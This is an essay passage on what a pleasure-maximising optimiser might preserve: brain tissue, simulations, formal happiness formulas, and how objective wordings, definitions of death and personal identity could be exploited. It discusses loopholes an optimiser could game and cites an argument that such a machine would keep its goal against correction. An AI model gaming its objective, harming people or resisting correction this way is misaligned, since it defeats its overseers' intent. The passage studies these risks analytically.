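The company Bexorg now applies the pig technique to human brains to test drugs under more realistic conditions. Irzyk (2026), in *This Week In Science*, reports that it takes brains from people who donated their bodies to science, pumps oxygenated fluid through them and removes waste. The brains show very little coordinated firing, and the company keeps them under anaesthetic to reduce it further. Lledo, in *Neither alive nor dead*, attributes the venture to the shortcomings of animal models and to government pressure to move away from animal experiments. Bexorg's work shows that much of a human brain's tissue can be kept going outside the body, but because the brains are anaesthetised, it can't show whether an isolated human brain can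 feel.

### Growing a reward circuit

An optimiser might prefer to grow brain tissue from stem cells rather than take it from a person's brain. Small three-dimensional pieces of tissue grown this way are called brain organoids. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (2025) describes how their cells arrange themselves into structures and networks that resemble parts of a developing brain. Some organoids have survived for more than nine months and grown cells that respond to light. According to *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*, cortical organoids have shown electrical activity at six months like that of a fetus in the middle or later stages of development.

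Reumann and colleagues came closest to growing a reward circuit. In a 2023 paper on modelling the human dopamine system, they grew tissue resembling the ventral midbrain, the striatum and the cortex, and fused the three pieces in a row. Dopamine neurons from the midbrain piece grew into the other two and formed working connections. Long exposure to cocaine changed the tissue's structure and activity, and the changes remained after the exposure ended.

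This tissue's response to cocaine needn't involve pleasure, because the circuit reproduces the dopamine pathway, which in rodents drives wanting and leaves liking unchanged. Reumann and colleagues were not trying to build a hotspot. The tissue has also never received a taste, sound or touch to enjoy. Bayne and colleagues note that this lack of contact with the world may count against consciousness in organoids, but that an organoid also grows as an intact whole, without the disruption that surgery causes. They add that tests developed on adults could be wrong about organoids in either direction, since an organoid might be conscious with very different patterns of activity.

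### What the theories of consciousness imply

Since isolated tissue can't report anything, an optimiser would have to rely heavily on a theory of consciousness. Researchers have several, and *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* notes that these differ on which conditions are necessary or sufficient for consciousness.

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and speech. In the neural version of the theory, the broadcast is a sudden burst of widespread activity involving frontal and parietal areas, or other circuits that do the same job. A hotspot in a dish has no other systems to receive a broadcast, so on this theory its activity would be unconscious however strong it was.

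According to recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed mainly to explain vision, a signal passing forward through the brain isn't felt until later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Some of the evidence on vegetative patients fits this. In an experiment Graham describes, Boly and colleagues played sounds to patients and found that connections from the frontal cortex back to the temporal cortex were weaker in vegetative patients than in minimally conscious ones.

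A hotspot has some local feedback, and the hotspots in the accumbens and ventral pallidum influence each other, so a supporter of this theory could accept that a reward circuit feels something. But most brain tissue contains some feedback. Unless the theory specifies which feedback loops matter, it gives an optimiser little help in choosing between a hotspot and any other small piece of brain.

According to integrated information theory, whether tissue is conscious depends on its causal structure. The theory assigns each system a quantity, Φ, that measures how much the system's parts affect one another beyond what they would if the system were divided. A system is conscious only if its Φ is higher than that of every overlapping system, including its own parts and any larger system it belongs to. As *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* explains, parts of a conscious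 system can contribute to its experience without being conscious themselves.

This implies that an optimiser might create a new subject by cutting a hotspot out of a brain. Suppose the hotspot has a Φ of 2 and the brain around it has a Φ of 100. While they are connected, only the brain is conscious. If the optimiser removes the hotspot and keeps it alive, the hotspot no longer belongs to a system with a higher Φ, so it may gain a faint experience of its own. But under the theory, the quality of an experience also depends on causal structure, so the hotspot's experience might not be pleasant once it had lost its connections to the rest of the brain.

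| Living tissue | Global workspace | Recurrent processing | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated hotspot | No experience | Doubtful, as it has only local loops | Perhaps a faint experience, not necessarily pleasant |
| Reward circuit | Probably none | Possible | Possible, if its parts interact closely enough |
| Brainstem with forebrain parts | Doubtful, unless other circuits replace the cortex's broadcast | Possible, if enough loops remain | Possible |
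| Whole active brain without a body | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bayne and colleagues also discuss externalist theories, on which the physical basis of consciousness extends into the body and its surroundings. These imply that even a whole, fully active brain in a tank would feel nothing. The vivid memories of some paralysed patients count against a strong version of this view, although their brains were never completely isolated.

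All these theories are about whether something is felt, but pleasure also has to feel good. A piece of tissue could meet the conditions for consciousness and have only neutral experiences, so an optimiser that relied on the table alone would overestimate its chance of producing pleasure.

### How far can a brain be divided?

In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), a short story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, scientists keep a dying man's brain alive in a tank and give him wonderful experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. When an accident splits the brain in two, they put the halves in separate tanks and use equipment to carry signals between them. They then realise that if they know in advance which signals would cross, they can instead fit each half with a device that supplies those signals at the right moments. Each half fires exactly as before, but neither affects the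 other. The scientists go on dividing the brain in this way until every neuron has its own tank and fires on a schedule.

No single step seems large enough to destroy the man's happiness, because every neuron fires just as it would have in his head. Yet it is very hard to believe that billions of unconnected neurons, perhaps in different cities, together make up a man enjoying himself.

The most suspicious step is replacing real signals with scheduled ones, because after that a disturbance in one half would no longer change what happened in the other. According to integrated information theory, the experience of the whole brain would then end, though each half might still have an experience of its own. Global workspace theory seems to give a similar answer, because neither half broadcasts to the other any longer. Someone who thinks that only the pattern of firing matters has to accept that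 the scattered neurons would still produce the experience, and an optimiser following that view could spread one moment of pleasure across any number of tanks.

An isolated hotspot would be much like one of Zuboff's pieces. In the rat experiments, the drugs needed a taste to amplify, so an optimiser would have to supply the signals that a taste would have produced, which it could do with a recording. The hotspot would then behave just as it does in a person enjoying a dessert. That would be enough for pleasure if pleasure depends only on the hotspot's activity, but not if it depends on the exchange between the hotspot and the rest of the brain.

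A device that responded to the hotspot instead of following a schedule would restore the exchange. The pleasure might then survive, if a machine can do what the missing brain did.

### From a hotspot to a whole brain

An isolated hotspot probably feels nothing. Animals and people can lose most of their hotspots and still show pleasure, and under global workspace theory, such a small system can't have experiences. But an optimiser that maximises expected pleasure might choose hotspots anyway. A hotspot of one cubic centimetre is about a twelfth of 1 percent of a human brain, so on the simple assumptions of the megawatt example, it would use about one six-thousandth of the power of a whole person. If a hotspot would feel as much pleasure as a person whenever it felt anything, the optimiser would prefer hotspots to people even if the chance that they felt anything were only one in 5,000. Equal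 pleasure is a very generous assumption for so little tissue. If a hotspot could feel at most a thousandth as much as a person, the chance would have to exceed one in six for the optimiser to prefer hotspots.

A reward circuit made up of the accumbens, the ventral pallidum and their connections would be a better candidate, because the ventral pallidum contains the only hotspot whose loss is known to turn liking into disgust. The circuit would still lack the brainstem circuits that produce the simplest reactions to taste, and no experiment has shown that it can feel anything on its own. An optimiser that kept only this circuit would be relying mainly on recurrent processing theory or integrated information theory being correct.

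The smallest system for which there is serious evidence of pleasure is a brainstem with the thalamus, the hypothalamus and some forebrain tissue. The evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly. Suppose such a system makes up a tenth of the brain and uses 2 watts. One megawatt could then run 500,000 of them, 50,000 whole brains without bodies, or 10,000 people. If each system could feel as much pleasure as a person, the optimiser would prefer them to whole brains whenever the chance that they feel pleasure exceeded 10 percent. The children's laughter makes a higher chance seem reasonable. So even an optimiser that cared only about pleasure that somebody really feels could have a good case for discarding the cortex, and with it almost everything that makes one person different from another.

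A whole brain without a body would very probably feel pleasure if it were fully active and received the right signals, although nobody has yet shown this. Experiments with livers suggest that its life support might be demanding. Bayne and colleagues suggest that a revived brain might stay conscious for only a short time without outside input. If so, the optimiser would have to give it something like a world to perceive, though that world could be very small and repetitive.

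## Would a simulation of the tissue feel pleasure?

If a machine can replace the parts of the brain that a hotspot normally exchanges signals with, it may be able to replace the hotspot too. An optimiser would have good reason to try, since software needs no blood supply and can be copied with very few resources. But under an experience objective, even a billion copies would have no value if the simulation felt nothing.

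### From a fly's brain to a mouse's cortex

Neuroscientists have simulated an animal's reaction to sugar. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of a fruit fly's whole brain, with more than 125,000 simplified neurons connected according to a map of a real fly's brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the tube a fly eats through. Nobody knows whether a real fly enjoys sugar, so we can learn little from the model about whether a simulation would feel pleasure.

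Simulations of mammals cover more neurons but less of the brain. The Blue Brain Project simulated about 31,000 neurons of rat cortex in 2015. In November 2025, a team that included the Allen Institute ran a model of a mouse's whole cortex, with about 9 million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Neither model contains the nucleus accumbens or the ventral pallidum, which lie below the cortex.

Progress towards a detailed simulation of a human brain is modest. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think such a simulation may be decades away, if it ever happens, although AI could speed up the research. Scanning a brain would only be a start. They imagine an emulation called Emma, whose developers average the scans of thousands of people. At first her mind is so disordered that she may have no beliefs or feelings. After the equivalent of several million years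 of trial and error, her mind still resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. An optimiser that aimed only to produce pleasure could skip most of this work if a small simulated circuit could feel it.

### Replacing neurons with chips

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do, whatever their material. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a related principle that would make simulated pleasure possible. He describes a brain's organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. He argues that two systems have the same experiences if they share this organisation in enough detail to fix all their behaviour and are in corresponding states.

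To defend this, he supposes the opposite. A man at a basketball game sees bright red and yellow uniforms. A silicon copy of his brain has the same organisation but feels nothing. Surgeons could turn the man's brain into the copy by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. His experience would have to end at some point during the replacement.

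If his experience ended suddenly, replacing a single neuron would switch off everything he felt, and putting it back would restore it all. No known law of nature works like that. If his experience faded, then halfway through he would see pale pink but still insist, and believe, that the uniforms were bright red, and he would complain of a throbbing headache when he felt only a twinge. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that anyone could be conscious, attentive and rational yet wrong about everything he was feeling, so he concludes that the silicon copy probably has experiences too.

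The argument applies equally to pleasure. If surgeons replaced a woman's hedonic tissue with chips while she ate a dessert, and her pleasure faded, she would still sincerely call the dessert delicious. People do misjudge their pleasures, but mostly when they look back on them.

A simulation might also feel the wrong thing, so an optimiser aiming for bliss could produce agony. Chalmers has another argument against this possibility, in which he imagines someone with a neural circuit, a silicon copy of it, and a switch between them. If the two produced different experiences, each flip of the switch would transform what she felt, yet she would notice nothing, because her brain's organisation would stay the same.

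He claims only that these arguments make his principle plausible. They also concern chips that replace neurons one by one, whereas an ordinary computer stores each simulated neuron as numbers in memory, which its processors update.

### Is a simulated brain like simulated water?

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) dispute the common objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. They argue that if consciousness depends on how a system's internal states affect one another, a computer that really has those internal relations has everything it needs to be conscious, even if its programmers call it a simulation. Anyone who disagrees has to identify something relevant that the computer lacks.

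Kanai and Ma's standard for "really" is that altering one internal state must change the others as it would in the brain, whatever the input. They require this because a giant lookup table could give the right output for every possible sequence of inputs without containing anything like the brain's internal processes. Bostrom's repeated minute of ecstasy would fail this test if the machine played back stored states, because altering one would leave the next unchanged. It could pass if the machine computed the minute afresh each time, so an optimiser that applied this standard would have to redo the computation for every repetition.

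### The case against ordinary computers

Under integrated information theory, by contrast, digital computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing" (Tononi and Koch 2014, *Consciousness*). The theory ties experience to physical causal structure, and a computer's wiring is the same whatever it simulates. Connected neurons in a brain affect one another directly, but in a simulation each neuron is a number in memory, and it affects another only when a processor fetches the numbers, does the arithmetic and stores the result.

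*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a worked example by Findlay and colleagues, in which a standard computer simulates a small integrated system. The computer reproduces everything the system does, but its causal structure is fundamentally different from the system's.

Chalmers has asked why the theory doesn't give ordinary computers at least some experience, since, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains, some part of a computer should have a Φ above zero. The computer might therefore have some faint experience, but this would depend on its hardware and wouldn't restore the simulated pleasure. An optimiser that simulated ecstasy might produce much the same feeling as one that simulated a toothache.

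Supporters of the theory accept the result that Chalmers found hard to believe. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) states that an unconscious system could behave in any way a conscious one can. A woman with a simulation in place of her brain could therefore praise a dessert exactly as before and feel nothing. A functionalist can object that nobody could confirm this by watching or questioning her.

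*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* suggests that functionalists have a similar problem, since it is unclear what behaviour would show that a lookup table contained a real global workspace. This is a good reply to anyone who judges machines by behaviour alone, but Kanai and Ma also look inside the machine. They disagree with integrated information theory about whether the internal causes that matter are those between the variables of the program or those between the physical parts that run it.

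The theory doesn't rule out silicon. Chips that physically affected one another as neurons do could have a high Φ, so an optimiser that took the theory seriously might build those instead of ordinary computers.

### Does pleasure need living cells?

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, rejects the replacement argument at its first step because he thinks no chip would behave exactly like a neuron. It might respond a millisecond late, for example. He thinks timing matters because brains combine the firing of neurons with slower electrical rhythms, which spread across large regions as ions move through cell membranes without making the cells fire. These rhythms make some neurons more likely to fire, and the firing changes the rhythms. A neuron that fires slightly later may become part of a different group of neurons.

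If he is right, replacing more and more neurons would change the man's behaviour, at first by a millisecond or a millimetre, then by more. His experience could fade as his behaviour changed, which is less strange than fading while he behaves exactly as before. According to Godfrey-Smith, having a computer calculate the rhythms would not help either. Numbers in memory can represent a wave, but he thinks experience needs a physical version of the process.

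He says the neuroscientist Anil Seth holds a related view. Seth argues that brains evolved to keep bodies alive by predicting and regulating things such as heart rate and blood chemistry, and that emotions are how this regulation feels. If so, pleasure might need a living body to regulate, or at least cells that must work to stay alive. A simulated cell doesn't die when its simulated energy runs out unless a programmer has written the program to represent its death.

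The best functionalist reply is that a brain doesn't stay exactly the same either. If a copy differs from a brain no more than the brain differs from itself an hour later, the difference is probably too small to remove pleasure. If the slow rhythms matter, engineers can add them to the organisation they copy, as Chalmers suggests for glial cells, the brain's supporting cells. Godfrey-Smith then has to explain why a physical wave matters when a computed one has the same effects on the simulated neurons. He says that his picture of the brain is a bet. His argument weakens Chalmers's case considerably, but it doesn't establish that software can't feel.

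### A definition that a few lines of code can satisfy

Formal definitions of happiness can require far less than any of these theories. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose one for programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They deliberately ignore whether such a program feels anything. At each step,

happiness = r + γV(next) − V(now)

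Here r is the reward the program has just received. V(now) is the program's estimate of total future reward before the step, and V(next) is its estimate afterwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

On this definition, happiness is the gap between what an agent gets, including any news about the future, and what it expected. In one example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane just as she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but the news is much worse, so she is unhappy. If she had expected a crash all along, the drink would leave her slightly happy.

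A loop of bliss eventually scores zero on this measure. Suppose a program receives a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9. Its future rewards are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Once the program has learned this, V is 10 both before and after each step, so its happiness is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Daswani and Leike prove that any agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero.

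An optimiser can get round this by preventing the program from learning. If V stays at the same value forever, the formula becomes r − (1 − γ)V, and a lower expectation gives a higher score:

| Permanent expectation V | Happiness at every step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −1,000 | 101 |

The last program needs only three stored numbers and a line of arithmetic. Every reward exceeds its prediction by as much as the previous one did, and the optimiser could raise the score further by lowering V again. Daswani and Leike note that such a pessimistic agent wouldn't act sensibly, but the optimiser doesn't need it to do anything.

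They didn't intend the formula as a goal for a powerful machine. They also warn that its values aren't comparable between agents, because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a million multiplies its happiness by a million. An objective that added up these values across programs would therefore have no clear meaning.

The evidence that the formula describes human happiness is weak. In data from a gambling game that 18,420 people played on their phones, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the happiness people reported. A model that just added up rewards did about as well, at 0.59. The formula is also closely related to a signal that neuroscientists associate with dopamine, which in rodents drives wanting rather than liking.

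### Does happiness need a world to be about?

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from a given amount of resources. In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, Armstrong (2015) argues that tiny programs can't be hedonium. His simplest example is a program that keeps a variable called "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats that it is ultimately happy. Only the label connects this program to happiness, so if English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would describe the greatest possible misery.

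Armstrong thinks symbols get their meaning by corresponding to a world. Napoleon's thoughts at Waterloo were about a battle, and a simulated Napoleon's thoughts could be about a simulated battle, because the simulated Napoleon's predictions could succeed or fail. Armstrong denies that the same is true of a brain that forms by chance in space and happens to go through the same states for a day, because there is no battle for it to be right or wrong about.

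Simulating happiness therefore takes a lot of computation. If the happy state involves remembering an earlier happy day, the program has to store memories, retrieve them and use them. Otherwise, "memory" is only another label. The program has to do this every time it runs, because a reference to a memory system that stays switched off would be just as empty as the label.

An expectation must be something that events can correct. In a program that repeats identically, each expectation is either right every time or wrong every time, so Armstrong doubts that it is still an expectation. By this standard, the program with V stuck at −1,000 has no expectations. Similarly, someone whose identity depends on exploring needs somewhere to explore, which a universe packed with copies of her doesn't provide. He concludes that the minimum an optimiser must keep may be larger than a single human mind, because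 it has to include enough of a world for the mind to interact with.

Commenters on the post objected, among other things, that a high minimum would only limit how densely an optimiser could pack pleasure into the universe, and that an animal might be just as happy as a person while needing far fewer concepts. Armstrong answered that a definition satisfied by animals wouldn't require high-level agents. This is a large concession, because an optimiser told to maximise pleasure has no reason to require them either.

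Another objection was that people with electrodes in their brains, or perhaps even brains without bodies, could apparently feel real pleasure while doing little else, so it would be odd if simulations of them needed rich lives. Armstrong asked whether people who never used their memories weren't, in effect, already lobotomised. They might be, but lobotomised patients seem to have kept most of their capacity for pleasure.

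Armstrong's argument is most convincing for pleasures that are about something, such as pride in a daughter. It is much less convincing for the taste of sugar, which may not need to represent anything to be pleasant. If pleasure is simply a way of feeling, he has shown that a label isn't enough to produce it, but he hasn't shown that it requires an outside world.

### Trying to build hedonium

Illusionists about consciousness accept that a burned finger hurts, but deny that the hurt has a private, indescribable quality beyond what the brain does. On this view, nothing about pleasure is unknowable in principle, so one illusionist has proposed that philosophers and neuroscientists try to design hedonium. A small team would study what happens in the brain when people judge that they are enjoying something, then work out which of those processes a simple system would need.

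The proposal's author gives illusionism about a 60 percent chance of being true, doesn't want to fill the universe with hedonium, and hopes the work would also help people decide how to treat AI systems. The obvious objection is that neuroscience is far from a full account of pleasure, and better AI tools might make the work easier later. The author answers that decisions about AI may come before then, so even rough guesses would be useful.

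A harder problem is deciding which features of pleasure matter. Most animals don't laugh when they are happy or curse when they are in pain, as people do, but that is a poor reason to think their feelings are unimportant. On an illusionist view, someone has to choose which functions count, because there is no hidden quality that some systems have and others lack. An experience objective would then be much more like a marker objective.

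### Language agents and wellbeing

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing software may have wellbeing even if it isn't conscious. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a large language model with text files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. On many philosophical theories, a stored goal that guides behaviour in this way is a desire. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, a successful party makes the agent better off.

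They are more cautious about pleasure. If pleasure is a way of feeling, they think language agents probably lack it. If pleasure is explained by desire, they think an agent might have it, perhaps after a small change that makes it assess how far each action has advanced its goals.

They also deny that wellbeing requires consciousness. They imagine a being that behaves like a human and has desires but no experiences, then give it a constant experience of plain white, or of mild pleasure. They find it odd that either addition should make satisfying its desires good for it. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that constant mild pleasure would create a subject with wellbeing, but that satisfying its desires would benefit it only if those desires were connected to its feelings. He compares unconscious AI to plants, which can be healthy without having wellbeing. Fanciullo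 (2025), in *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?*, argues that the leading theories of wellbeing don't imply that current AI systems have it.

Veit's plants are a strong counterexample to the idea that anything capable of possessing something good must have wellbeing. In any case, an objective that counts pleasure would ignore satisfied desires that involve no pleasure. But if a programmer replaced "pleasure" with "wellbeing" and accepted Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view, the optimiser might need even fewer resources, because it could write vast numbers of simple agents that wanted only things that were already true.

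Researchers have already optimised something like pleasure in software. In *AI Wellbeing*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, Ren, Li, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier. They turned the answers into a scale, on which positive personal reflection scored +2.30 and attempts to make the model break its rules scored −1.63. They then searched for "euphorics", inputs that push the score as high as possible. These include a text about sunlight, fresh bread and good friends, and images that look like noise to people but that the models describe as kittens and smiling faces. In contrived choices, models preferred a euphoric text to saving a human life.

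Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, accepts that language models have internal states that range from positive to negative and respond systematically to events. But he finds much less evidence that these states do what pleasure does, such as motivating a model to seek more of whatever caused them. They might instead be preferences, value judgements, or part of playing a character. In a study by the AI company Anthropic, a model used the same internal representations for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters, which is what one would expect if it represented emotions without having any.

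Ren and colleagues also report that models try to end bad experiences when they can. This behaviour is closer to the right kind of evidence, but like a rat's lever pressing, it could reflect wanting without feeling.

### Which objectives would accept a simulation?

A marker objective written for neurons excludes software. If it counts activated opioid receptors in living cells of the nucleus accumbens, a simulation scores zero because it has no receptors. The optimiser then has to keep biological tissue, even if software can feel pleasure.

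Software can satisfy a marker objective that specifies a pattern, and the optimiser may not even need to run a simulation. The Kragel signature, the decoder that distinguishes brain scans of pleasant experiences from others, covers 35,291 small regions of the brain. At four bytes per region, a file containing the highest-scoring pattern would be about 141 kilobytes, so one gigabyte could hold about 7,000 copies. An objective that accepted any physical record of the pattern would reward the optimiser for filling disks with this file. To prevent that, the programmer would have to require states that cause one another in the right way, much as Kanai and Ma do.

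If an optimiser's objective is defined by experience, its choices depend on how likely it thinks each theory of consciousness is. Suppose it gives functionalism a 40 percent chance of being true, integrated information theory 30 percent, and the view that feeling requires living cells 30 percent. If a circuit would feel pleasure in living tissue, an ordinary simulation of it then has a 40 percent chance of feeling pleasure, and chips that physically affect one another as neurons do have a 70 percent chance. The chips would be a better choice than the simulation if they used less than 1.75 times as many resources. Living tissue would certainly feel pleasure, but the optimiser would still prefer the simulation if tissue used more than 2.5 times as many resources as the simulation, even though the simulation would probably feel nothing.

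## Can the wording of the objective keep people whole?

A programmer who doesn't want an optimiser to settle for tissue or software can try to exclude both when she writes the objective. The obvious place to do this is the membership condition, which determines whose pleasure counts.

Muehlhauser and Helm offer a way to test any wording. They imagine a genie that will enforce whatever principles you give it, exactly as you state them, throughout the universe and forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after a creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows orders literally, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

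The programmer may not get a chance to correct her wording later. Häggström (2021) explains why in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, using the example of a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. If someone suggests that it should preserve ecosystems instead, it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its current goal. A machine maximising pleasure in brains would likewise judge a request to maximise something else by how much pleasure in brains the change would produce.

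### Five wordings

The table shows what an optimiser would probably keep alive under each of five wordings of the objective. It assumes that the optimiser measures felt pleasure correctly, can perform any surgery, and maximises the total.

| Wording | What the optimiser would probably keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Maximise pleasure" | Tissue or software, and no people | Anything that feels pleasure counts, and people use a lot of resources |
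| "Maximise pleasure in human brains" | Human brains in tanks, many of them newly grown and perhaps incomplete | Bodies use resources without adding to the score |
| "Maximise pleasure in living humans" | Motionless bodies with just enough brain to be alive and feel pleasure | A human can be alive without being able to think, speak or move |
| "Maximise pleasure in the people alive today" | The same eight billion people, in the most reduced form that still counts as them | The optimiser can't replace anyone, but nothing protects their abilities |
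| "Maximise pleasure in people who remain able to think, move and refuse" | People with working minds and bodies, perhaps with altered desires | The wording protects abilities, but not what people want to do with them |

The second wording doesn't require an intact brain, because people who have had a stroke or a lobotomy still have human brains. The programmer could require at least 80 percent of a normal brain by weight, but the optimiser would then have a reason to keep exactly 80 percent.

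The last wording is much better than the others because it mentions what people can do. But an optimiser could easily satisfy it if "move" meant bending a finger and "think" meant having any thought at all. It could also leave people able to refuse but make sure they never wanted to, or let them refuse and ignore the refusal. The programmer could prevent this last problem by counting a person's pleasure only if the machine stops when that person tells it to. The programmer would then need a rule for people who change their minds, like the woman with the thalamic electrode who begged her family to keep the control away from her and soon demanded it back.

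### When is a human alive?

The third wording depends on the difference between a living human and a dead one. Doctors and lawyers have worked hard to define that difference, but for patients in hospitals rather than brains in tanks.

*A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death* (Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, 2025) is the accepted guidance in Britain. It defines death as the permanent loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. Doctors can confirm both losses by establishing that the brainstem has permanently stopped working.

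Forty of 56 American jurisdictions have adopted the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* of 1980, and the other 16 have similar rules, according to Pope in *Brain Death Statutes*. Under the Act, a person is dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly stopped. Before 1980 the states had different rules, and according to the history *Defining Death Anew*, people were uneasy that identical patients could be dead in one state and alive in another.

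A patient in a vegetative state, whose brainstem still works, is alive under both definitions. A patient on a ventilator whose brainstem has permanently stopped but whose cortex still has some function is dead in Britain, but arguably alive under the American Act because part of her brain still works. Neither definition requires memory, language or movement. An optimiser told to maximise pleasure in living humans would have to keep more than the legal minimum only if pleasure needs more. The children born with almost no cortex suggest that it may not need much more.

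It is unclear whether the optimiser would have to keep the body. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges lists decapitation as a conclusive sign of death, but its definition of death requires the loss of the capacity for consciousness. If a machine kept a severed head conscious, the person would not be dead by that definition. Decapitation is a reliable sign in hospitals only because nobody can keep a severed head alive. An optimiser could therefore remove heads if it followed the definition, but not if it relied on the sign.

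The American Act is no clearer about a head in a tank, because the heart and lungs are gone but a machine still circulates the blood. Transplant surgeons already face a milder version of this problem where the law defines death as the permanent end of circulation, because they sometimes restore circulation to part of a donor's body after doctors have declared death. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, from a European transplant conference, recommends defining death everywhere as the permanent absence of brain function. That would help the surgeons, but it would also give an optimiser that had to keep people alive less reason to preserve the rest of the body.

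Even the word "permanent" creates a difficulty. The Academy chose it over "irreversible", which it had used in 2008. In *An Alternative to Brain Death*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that if a patient's heart has stopped but could be restarted, a doctor who decides whether to restart it also decides whether the patient was already dead before the decision. He prefers "irreversible", by which he means irreversible in principle rather than with present equipment.

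A rule against killing could be weakened by how it defines death. A machine might stop people's hearts, store their bodies in the cold, and count them as alive because it planned to revive them or because revival was possible. They would feel nothing in storage, so this wouldn't increase pleasure, but it would let the machine obey the rule and use the resources elsewhere.

### Which part of a human is the person?

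The programmer could supply a list of names for "the people alive today", which makes the phrase sound more precise than "living humans". But the optimiser then has to track each person through whatever it does to them. Suppose Omar is on the list, and the machine moves his brain to a tank and keeps it conscious. The pleasure felt in the tank counts towards the objective only if the being there is still Omar.

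Animalists think that people are biological organisms. Olson (2016), in *The remnant-person problem*, explains what this implies about moving a brain. When surgeons remove a person's liver, the organism stays behind. If a brain is just another organ, Omar stays behind too, as a body with an empty head. The being in the tank may remember his life and wrongly believe that it is Omar.

This would protect Omar's body quite well. An optimiser that used animalism would lose his score by removing his brain, so it would leave the brain in place. But it could still paralyse him or erase his memory, since an animal survives both. It may also be able to keep his score if it removed the brainstem along with the brain. Francescotti (2021) notes that some philosophers might count a whole detached brain as an organism if something kept it working, though this is much less plausible for the cerebrum, the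 large upper part of the brain, by itself.

McMahan thinks we are not organisms. He thinks that if surgeons moved his cerebrum into his identical twin's head, he would go with it, while his old body might survive in a vegetative state. He also points to real cases of twins with two heads and one torso. There seem to be two people but only one organism. They can't both be that organism, because then they would be the same person, and neither twin has a better claim to be it. So neither is the organism, and presumably nobody else is one either.

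He concludes that each of us is an embodied mind, which lasts as long as the relevant parts of the brain can still support consciousness. He asks readers to imagine having worsening dementia. Most would expect to exist as long as somebody was still conscious in their body, since it is hard to see who else it could be.

On McMahan's view, Omar is in the tank. The view fits most people's intuitions about transplants better than animalism does, but it gives Omar much less protection. If he would survive advanced dementia, he would also survive a machine that deliberately removed his memories, skills and character. The optimiser would only have to keep enough of his brain for him to stay conscious and keep feeling pleasure.

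On a third view, which goes back to John Locke, a person's survival depends on continuing memories and character. An optimiser would have to preserve Omar's mind in some detail. But unless the view also requires the same brain, an exact copy might qualify, perhaps even one in software. And if surgeons put each half of his brain into a different head, both patients might remember being Omar, but they can't both be him because they are two people. If the programmer counts both anyway, the machine can raise its score by making more copies of him.

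### A puzzle about the brain in the tank

Olson discusses a puzzle that the philosopher Mark Johnston raised for animalism. If Omar is the body with the empty head, someone else seems to be thinking in the tank. Johnston calls this thinker a remnant person. If the remnant person existed before the operation, two people were sharing Omar's skull. If not, the surgeons created a person just by cutting away the tissue that had kept the brain alive, which is very hard to believe. Olson adds that putting the brain into a new body would apparently destroy the remnant person, although the transplant would only replace its missing parts.

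Olson considers several answers. The brain might become a person only when it leaves the head, but then the rest of the body must have been preventing it from thinking. The thoughts in the tank might belong to the brainless body in another room. Or there might be no such object as a detached brain, only particles arranged like one. He calls these proposals "a bit wild" and wishes he had a better answer. But he argues that animalism's main rival, the view that a person is made of the same matter as an organism but is not an organism, has much the same problem.

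Derek Parfit's solution was that we are the thinking parts of human animals. Omar was part of an animal before the operation and is the same part on its own afterwards, so the surgeons neither create nor destroy anyone. This seems to be the neatest answer, and it is also the most convenient for an optimiser that would discard bodies.

A programmer could avoid solving the puzzle by counting Omar's pleasure only if his body is alive, his brain is still in it, and he has kept most of his memories and character. A machine that met all three conditions would satisfy animalists, McMahan and Locke's followers. But some real people would fail the third condition. The pleasure of someone with advanced dementia would no longer count, so the machine would no longer have any reason to look after her.

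### Totals, averages and lists

The optimiser also needs a rule for combining people's scores. Suppose the only people are Ana, Ben and Carla, whose pleasure is 4, 5 and 9. A machine can leave them alone or use the same resources in one of three other ways:

| What the machine does | Scores | Total | Average | Total for the three people listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | 4, 5, 9 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
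| Kills Ana and Ben and spends everything on Carla | 12 | 12 | **12** | 12 |
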